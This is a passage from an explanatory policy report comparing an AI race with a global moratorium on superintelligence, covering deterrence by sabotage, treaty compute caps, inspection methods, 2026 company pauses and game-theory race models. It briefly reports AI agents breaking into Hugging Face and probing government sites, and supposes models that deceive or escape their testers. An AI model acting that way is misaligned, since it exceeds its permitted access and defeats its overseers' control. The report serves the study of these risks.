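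By Aschenbrenner's own figures, a four-month lead like the one over open-weight models would be worth only 40 months of ordinary progress, even at ten times the normal pace. For the lead to be worth 20 years, progress would have to be 60 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner allows for something like this in a rapid *intelligence explosion*, where AI systems improve AI research and each generation builds a better one. He thinks a few months could separate human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. Hacking alone might then be enough to shut down an enemy's forces.

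If hacking isn't enough, the leader needs factories to build weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states rarely turn such advances into military dominance quickly. Military strength still depends on large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has developed more slowly than software. A state that designs a better drone but can't mass-produce it may lose its lead before it can build many of them.

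Followers also have an easier job than leaders. They know which methods worked, and they can train a model on a better model's answers (*distillation*) or steal the better model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place today's AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where a company at level 5 could resist the most determined operations of a leading state. They don't think a few months of quick fixes would raise these companies to level 4 or 5. A thief would still need the chips and the skill to run the stolen model, but China has plenty of both.

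Aschenbrenner can reply that this is why he wants a government project. Better security would preserve more of the lead, and AI might help to provide it. The reply is good if security comes first. If a government starts the race now and secures the laboratories three years later, its rivals will have obtained much of the research it funded.

A very fast intelligence explosion could create a large lead without any of this, but it would also leave people the least time to keep the AI under control. If they lose control, no state has the advantage. Katzke and Futerman add that control methods that work on one generation of AI may fail on a much more capable one. Racing also reduces the time for safety work when progress is slower. If it doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation, or use it in their own work, before the next one replaces it.

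A decisive advantage may still be possible, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower their estimate of the benefits only modestly. But gaining that lead requires progress that is fast enough to outpace every rival and slow enough for people to control, and nobody knows whether any pace meets both conditions.

### The Manhattan Trap

Advocates of racing to build superintelligence assume that it brings decisive military power and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman apply these premises to China, which would then see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and have reason to stop the project before it was finished.

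They consider three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size needs so much power and so many chips that people would notice. Or China might hold back from war because it expects to win the race, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety.

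Espionage makes matters worse. If Chinese spies can get into the project, China keeps up and the American effort brings little advantage. If they can't, China may conclude that it has to attack.

A supporter of racing can answer that states often put up with a rival's growing power. An attack on American data centres could lead to nuclear war, which would threaten China's survival more certainly than a superintelligence that might never work. Katzke and Futerman reply that Chinese leaders might think they could keep a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike from escalating, and part of the danger is that they might be wrong.

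The argument is strongest against people who are sure of both premises. A government that only suspects AI will be decisive has less reason to race, but its rivals also have less reason to attack. A race could also lead to war in other ways. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so both sides have a stake in the island even without superintelligence.

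### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that rivals would act to stop a state from gaining dominance through AI, and want to use this threat to keep the peace. In the arrangement they propose, no state tries to dominate, because each expects the others to sabotage its project. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

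The sabotage could escalate in steps. The attacker could begin with espionage, such as reading a company's internal messages. It could then turn to covert sabotage, using an insider to alter the training data or hackers to make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly and nobody is sure why. Next could come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, and then missile strikes. As a last resort, the attacker could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

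Defending against all of this would be very hard. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders could still sabotage it. They think the balance will exist by default but must be maintained. They recommend that states tell each other beforehand how they would respond to each kind of project, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a site that only runs a chatbot. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but hope it will give states a reason to agree on verification.

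Several things could upset this balance. Unlike a nuclear attack, a training run aimed at superintelligence could be mistaken for one meant to produce a commercial product. Deterrence also requires the other side to know about the threat, but a state that reveals how it would break into a rival's data centre gives the rival a chance to fix the flaw.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important projects to become harder to hack, perhaps because AI will find and repair their weaknesses. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, only missiles remain, with no less dangerous steps to try first. Better algorithms and chips will also reduce the need for large data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. They conclude that deterrence might slow AI for a while but probably couldn't stop it permanently. They can't say whether deterrence carries a higher risk of nuclear war than a race does.

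MAIM works best as a way to gain time for an agreement. It still weakens the case for pursuing strategic advantage, because a state can ruin a rival's project without a stable system of deterrence, perhaps with one successful attack on a power plant.

### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

Both sides appeal to the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

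The Manhattan Project shows that a government can move quickly after a slow start. Aschenbrenner recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first research funding, which was only $6,000. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. At its height the project took about 0.4% of American GDP, which a rich country can easily afford.

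The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging precedent for secrecy and alliances. Soviet spies obtained key information from the project. Aschenbrenner's model for an AI alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the bomb. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and Britain then built its own bomb. This history may make other countries wary if the United States asks them to merge their AI efforts with its own.

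The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949, and the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, point to the arms race that followed. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would escalate to nuclear war at between one in three and even. Aschenbrenner cites nuclear non-proliferation as proof that American leadership can restrain other countries. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, when five states already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union helped write it. Two rivals with a common interest produced the treaty, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner's critics recommend.

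Supporters can reasonably reply that an AI that does research might make the leader's advantage grow, whereas having an atomic bomb doesn't help anyone invent the next weapon. A four-year monopoly on superintelligence could therefore achieve far more than a four-year monopoly on the bomb. But the prospect of a growing lead gives rivals more reason to attack early, and data centres are easier to reach than the wartime atomic laboratories, which were far beyond the range of German bombers.

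The wartime scientists also feared a German bomb that was nowhere near completion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence in China's public statements or investments that it was racing to AGI. China may have started racing since then, and if it hasn't, an American crash programme would probably prompt it to.

### American policy in late 2026

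The US government has adopted the language of strategic advantage more fully than it has adopted the plan. President Trump said that America "is going to win" the AI race, in a speech quoted in *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called victory imperative. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 blog post that checks Aschenbrenner's forecasts, rates those on computing and energy higher than those on politics. The leading American companies have not merged into a national project and still compete with one another.

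The United States has both loosened and tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip though not its best, to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules that let officials consider such sales case by case instead of normally refusing them. The tighter limits of November 2026 apply to chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in data centres abroad.

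Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and fund the next generation of chips. That might preserve a commercial lead for years. Someone who expects transformative AI within five years should find this a poor trade-off, because the buyers get the compute now and the benefits of their dependence come later.

The administration has mostly tried to avoid regulation that might slow American companies down. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. Companies have also used the race to argue against other rules. OpenAI, for example, told the government that limits on training with copyrighted material would help China. Light regulation may help the companies move fast, but the voluntary White House accord can't compel them to protect their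 models from foreign spies, and Aschenbrenner argues that theft is the most likely way for the United States to lose its lead.

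## What a global moratorium would halt, how it would be checked and how it would end

Supporters of a global moratorium think that whoever won a race to superintelligence would probably lose control of it, so they want every country to stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but others were free to continue, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

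Scher, Barnett and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a 15-article treaty that would put the United States and China in charge. They admit that neither government wants such a treaty yet and describe most of its numbers as guesses.

### What the drafts would ban

Nobody can reliably predict what a new AI model will be able to do before it is trained. Treaty drafts therefore limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOP), which is easier to measure. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and regulating those above 10²¹. Scher and colleagues also set their cap at 10²⁴, and require approval and monitoring from 10²². The two caps aren't quite equal, because Miotti counts 32-bit operations and Scher and colleagues count 16-bit ones.

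A cap of 10²⁴ operations is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and because better algorithms keep getting more out of the same amount of training. Under their draft, people could keep using existing models but could use no more than another 10²³ operations to improve one. Miotti's text also bans the possession and use of systems above the cap, which governments could hardly enforce for models that anyone can already download.

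In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for preventing both human-level general AI and superintelligence. His worked example limits training to 10²⁷ operations and running a model to 10²⁰ operations per second. This training cap would disrupt the industry far less than a cap of 10²⁴, which is a thousand times lower, but it would also make a dangerous model more likely to appear below the cap.

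A cap on training can't stop progress by itself, because researchers can learn to get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways to spread one training run across many sites. Work on medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue. For training runs above 10²² operations, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues think restricting research is normally a bad idea but make an exception here. The restrictions would be hard to apply narrowly, since a training technique discovered in a medical project may work just as well on a general-purpose model.

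The drafts also ban superintelligence directly. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, their draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

Two other plans rely less on a fixed worldwide ban. *A Narrow Path* begins with national laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, followed by international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing them. ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti founded, has a brief for lawmakers that would require developers to get a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Its British brief adds a licence for data centres above 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. These data centres would also have to check who their customers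 are. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposes a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Development above a compute threshold could continue under audit, but a network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk became unacceptable.

| | Miotti | *A Narrow Path*, with ControlAI's licences | Existential Risk Observatory | Scher and colleagues |
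|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Ban above 10²⁴, regulation above 10²¹ | No superintelligence for 20 years; licence above 10²⁵ | Audits above a compute threshold | Ban above 10²⁴, approval above 10²² |
| What starts the halt | The treaty takes effect | Countries pass laws | Institutes find the risk unacceptable | The treaty takes effect |
| Who checks | States report their own hardware; an agency comes later | National regulators, then international institutions | AI safety institutes | US and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body |
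| Response to violations | Report to the UN Security Council | Regulator withholds the licence | Institutes order a pause | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| What ends the halt | Compelling evidence that the agency can build such AI safely | Better institutions, after 20 years | Institutes accept the risk | A long record of success in alignment, and other safeguards |

The best-known demand for a ban is a statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement includes no threshold, inspectors or penalties, and no way to decide when scientists agree or the public has consented. This lack of detail made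 it easy to sign, so the signatures are weak evidence of support for any particular treaty.

### When the halt would begin

A conditional treaty avoids stopping too soon, and a government that doubts the danger can sign it without conceding that the danger is real. But the safety institutes would have to recognise the danger before a training run had gone too far, and they have no reliable way to do this.

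Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because a dangerous model can do harm as soon as somebody runs it. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to control how every copy was used, as well as the training of new models. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously need such control. Models have improved much since then, so a halt agreed now might have to restrict some uses too.

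Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers a late pause. He expects an extra month to improve safety the most when researchers have a highly capable system to study but haven't yet deployed it widely. A late pause works if researchers can still stop after building such a system. If the system might deceive its testers or escape from them, it's safer to stop before building it, even though researchers then learn less from each month of waiting.

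In Aguirre's example, the American government would start by asking companies to stop runs above 10²⁷ operations. It would press other countries to do the same, warning that it might lift the pause if they refused. This warning gives rivals a reason to join, but it also allows a single rival to end the pause by refusing.

### How inspectors would check

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a computer program. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to put every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into facilities it had declared to the technical body. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The rule would affect few hobbyists, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

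The figure of 16 fits the training limits. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A small group could therefore secretly pass the lower threshold much more easily than the upper one.

A government could use a hundred hidden clusters, costing about $50 million, to perform 10²⁴ operations in a week if the clusters worked together perfectly. In practice, slow connections between the sites would waste much of that capacity. The draft bans research on distributed training because it could reduce this waste. If that research succeeded anyway, the limit on cluster size would offer much less protection.

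Inspectors would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, satellite images and tips from employees. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect serious difficulty finding those with fewer than 100.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could watch the factories and follow each chip to a declared data centre. China's own chip industry makes this harder, and that industry would probably become more important if China expected to depend on foreign suppliers under a treaty.

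After locating the chips, inspectors have to find out what they are being used for. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent large-scale training but still let them run finished models. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, or repeat some of an operator's declared computations to check the results. If none of these methods gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and running a model less clear, because much of that training consists of running the model to produce attempts at a task.

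Chips might eventually do some of the checking automatically. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that perform a set amount of work and then stop until a regulator renews their licence. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop versions secure enough to resist a government, so people would have to inspect at first.

The ban on research would be harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview these researchers and track their job changes, and governments could offer asylum to anyone who exposed a secret project. But a handful of people working on a completely different approach to AI, using ordinary computers, could easily escape notice.

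The treaty's voting rules are another weakness. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspect site within 24 hours, but only after an executive council had approved the inspection unanimously. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the stricter Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote against it. Scher and colleagues rely on both countries' spies to make up for the veto. Spies may find a secret data centre, but they can't easily prove to the rest of the world what is happening inside.

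### Why a fixed cap weakens

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At this rate, if a model takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take 10²² in a little over four years. At the faster rate that Ball estimates, the same drop would take about three years.

The same trend gradually makes small hidden clusters dangerous. A training run that would take 16 chips two years today would take them about eight months after one year of progress and 27 days after three. Cheaper hardware adds to the danger, because $500,000 would by then buy more computing power. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

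Treaty bodies could lower the cap in response. Miotti's text provides for a review at least once a year. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny and building in a way to update it.

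A falling cap would eventually reach home computers. Scher and colleagues think monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it were possible, so they want to slow the progress itself. A research ban could help a great deal even if some people evaded it. If it cut the annual improvement from a factor of three to a factor of 1.3 (an invented figure), the cap would take almost 18 years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²², instead of four.

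### What would happen to violators

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would normally begin with questions, closer monitoring and sanctions. If a country still seemed to be building superintelligence, any member could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. That member would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. These powers would also apply against countries outside the treaty.

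Scher and colleagues point to the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so neither case shows how China or the United States would react to a strike on its own data centres. The danger of retaliation would be smaller under the treaty than under deterrence by sabotage, because both countries would have agreed beforehand on what they could not build. Even so, a country that had promised not to retaliate might still do so if attacked.

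The council would review each attack afterwards. The draft requires council decisions in general to be unanimous, so a superpower that attacked on poor evidence could presumably veto any finding against itself.

A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues concede that withdrawal is hard to prevent, and mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips, though these switches would also be tempting targets for hackers.

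### How the halt would end

Miotti's treaty would create an agency to study powerful AI. The cap could be lifted once the agency had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency would judge its own research, which is a poor arrangement if its staff are eager to build the technology.

Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for ending the moratorium. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. Strong protection against misuse would also be needed, and perhaps a single project under global monitoring to continue the work. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft has no article for determining when these conditions are met. It has no end date, and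 both the United States and China must agree to any amendment, so either could keep the ban in place. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary and doubt that five years would be enough.

Alignment is an especially awkward condition for ending a moratorium. Researchers can show that a method works on the models they are allowed to train, but the treaty exists because more capable models may behave differently. Some uncertainty would therefore remain when the halt ended, however long it had lasted.

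### How a halt could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could make things worse. Several concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If governments ignore the warnings and nothing terrible happens, the people who gave them lose credibility. A successful halt could also discredit them, because nobody would see the disaster it prevented. Scher and colleagues reply that it is better to stop too early than too late, because stopping too late can't be undone.

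Developers might also respond to a pause by moving to less cooperative countries or continuing in secret. An exemption for national security would push AI development into the military, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Miotti's ban explicitly covers military development. Scher and colleagues also cover military data centres, but would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive ones. Armies would probably insist on this restriction, but a government that wanted to cheat would choose a sensitive site for its banned work.

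Badly designed rules might slow only careful developers, who would spend their time on paperwork while others carried on. This is a serious objection to a halt that relies on companies' own reports. It is a weaker objection to a halt with inspectors in every large data centre, though such a halt is much harder to set up.

The best-known technical worry is *overhang*, the unused hardware and better algorithms that could build up during a halt and cause a sudden jump afterwards. Suppose a halt restricted only training runs and lasted five years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would be 243 times as efficient by the end. If the stock of chips also doubled every year (an invented rate), it would grow 32-fold. Developers could then resume with the equivalent of nearly 7,800 times as much compute as before, and nobody would have any experience with the models in between.

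The ban on algorithm and chip research partly addresses this, and the council could also limit the number of new chips made each year. Governments could release any remaining overhang in steps. In the example, they would first have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹, because the better algorithms would otherwise produce a large jump at the old cap. They could then raise it tenfold at a time, testing the new models before each increase. Four steps would cover the whole jump. This would work only if the developers and their governments remained patient after years of waiting.

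Bostrom also worries that a campaign for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic value and intensify the race, or provoke the industry into playing down the dangers and denying safety researchers influence. A pause might cause a recession that makes people more hostile to one another. It would also leave the world exposed for longer to other dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced, including the misuse of existing AI. He fears too that the enforcement system could push the world towards totalitarianism, or that a temporary ban could become permanent. But he accepts that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research.

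Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely each outcome on the list is, and preventing one can make another more likely. A treaty strict enough to prevent secret projects is more likely to last too long, while a looser one is more likely to push development into the least cooperative countries. He sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify that their biggest AI data centres are idle, which is much easier than checking what they are computing.

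Arms control offers some encouragement. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors monitored each other's former missile factories for years. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the great powers scrap warships they already had, much as a low compute cap would make AI developers give up plans already under way. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, which suggests that governments can start with what they can verify. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by a MIRI team member, describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which countries without the bomb gained access to nuclear power. Countries that joined an AI treaty could similarly keep using chips and existing models.

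Scher and colleagues say that such precedents show that governments can agree on these measures, not that the measures would work for AI. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention that banned it, and four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived both failures, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, it might not survive a similar failure of an AI moratorium.

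### Restraint in 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work in 2026, mostly for weeks at a time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

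In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause on training its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards.

So a company can stop when its own systems alarm it, even under heavy competition, but its rivals don't have to stop too. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week of OpenAI's broader pause. Bostrom expects a leader's pause to last only until a competitor catches up. Anthropic had already allowed for this in February, when it stopped promising to pause if it lacked a significant lead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

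Some people in the industry wanted more than separate pauses. In July, AI company employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators could tell the public whether a company was keeping its promises, but the two companies had not promised to slow down together.

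The American government rejected the idea. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press article *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). China's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November did not mention a slower pace.

Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations and secure channels between officials. The 2026 dialogue and incident channel belong near the start of that sequence. One of the next steps would be for each country to notify the other before its largest training runs, which neither has agreed to do.

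## When states gain by racing and when by stopping

A halt to AI development lasts only while its members prefer keeping it to breaking it. Advocates of racing doubt that any rival would keep it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, summarizes their argument that if one state doesn't build advanced AI, its rivals will. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this argument holds.

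### Two kinds of race

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. If the rival stops, racing brings an easy win, and if the rival races, stopping means defeat. So both race, although both would be better off if they both stopped. The name comes from a story in which police question two suspects separately, and each betrays the other though both would do better by staying silent.

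In a *trust game*, each state prefers to stop if the other stops, and to race if the other races. A joint halt is stable because neither side gains by breaking it, but a race is stable too, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma argument, and reject it partly because one state's racing makes its rival more likely to race.

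In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty needs penalties or rewards large enough to change what each side wants, whereas in a trust game, good evidence that the other side has stopped may be enough.

It is hard to tell from what people say which game they are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Someone in a trust game would answer this way, but someone in a prisoner's dilemma also has reason to, because he gains most if his rivals stop and he doesn't.

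### Knowing how close a rival is

The first well-known model of an AI race has no option to stop. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

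Armstrong and his co-authors solve the model separately for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The table gives the results of their formulas for two teams with full enmity. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so when the maximum capability is 4, skill counts for much more than recklessness.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, maximum capability 2 | Risk of disaster, maximum capability 4 |
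|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 8% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

This race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever the second team is close behind. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team can win only when the other is also weak, which happens less often. The ranking can change when the teams are less hostile. With enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is 56% if capabilities are private and 42% if they are public. Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk in the table's top left cell rises from zero to 60%.

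In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its parameter *m*, the decisiveness of the race, measures how reliably a small lead brings victory. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. In the paper's main example, public capabilities are safer than private ones when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

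Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they rushed to launch their own satellite within four months. In the missile race, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time Washington learned the truth in 1961, the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' 4. The cases fit the model, but both countries had many other reasons to build rockets.

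In both models, a disaster has a payoff of 0, so at full enmity it is no worse for a state than a rival's victory. That is a strange assumption about human extinction, and it removes the main reason a hostile government might have for stopping.

### When losing control is worse than losing the race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors, including Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

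In this model, two states each choose once whether to race or stop. The *capability gap* Δ is the leader's head start in computing power, research and wealth, and is zero for equal rivals. The *winner's advantage* *W* runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. *C* is the harm from losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The safety level *s* is the chance that a state keeps control if it wins. It is 1 for a state that stops and 0.85 for one that races.

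The last quantity, σ, is "technological uncertainty". Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations one of the two states always does. So σ measures luck, and is the inverse of the decisiveness *m*. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% for equal rivals. If one state races while the other stops, the effect is like adding 1 − *s* to the racing state's capability. With σ = 0.1, this raises an even chance of winning to 82%.

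A state with safety level *s*₁, facing a rival with safety level *s*₂, can expect a payoff of

P(win) × [*s*₁ − (1 − *s*₁)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*₂(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*₂)*C*].

The first part covers the cases in which the state wins, whether or not it keeps control. The second covers the cases in which the rival wins. The state then still gets 1 − *W* if the rival keeps control, but suffers the catastrophe too if the rival doesn't.

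Arithmetic from this formula, for equal rivals with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, gives the following payoffs to one state.

| What happens | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival stops | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It stops, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1 the state does better by racing whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At *C* = 4 it does better by matching the rival, so this is a trust game. At *C* = 10 it does better by stopping even if the rival races. Stopping alone lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival will probably win, but the stakes are so high that this reduction outweighs the loss of most of the state's chance of winning.

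The game changes at two values of *C*, which come from setting the payoffs of racing and stopping equal. Let *L* be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. The state stops if its rival stops once

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*L* / (1 − *s*) − 1,

and it stops even if its rival races once

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*L* / (1 − *s*) − 1.

For equal rivals, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The next table, also calculated from the paper's formulas, changes one value at a time.

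| Case | Stops if the rival stops, above | Stops even if the rival races, above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More luck, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader, with a gap of 0.2 | any *C* | 1.4 |
| Laggard, with a gap of 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues call the possible situations "worlds". In *Preemption*, a race is the only stable outcome. For equal rivals, this world covers every *C* below 1.6, including the prisoner's dilemma. In *Trust*, where *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, a race and a joint halt are both stable. In *Safe Harmony*, where *C* is above 8.9, both states stop. The remaining world, *Subversion*, occurs only when the rivals are unequal.

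A state can have good reason to stop without fully trusting its rival. At *C* = 2, it should stop only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to stop. At *C* = 4, a 31% chance is enough, and at *C* = 6, a 13% chance. So a government that greatly fears losing control could reasonably stop on fairly weak evidence that its rival will stop too.

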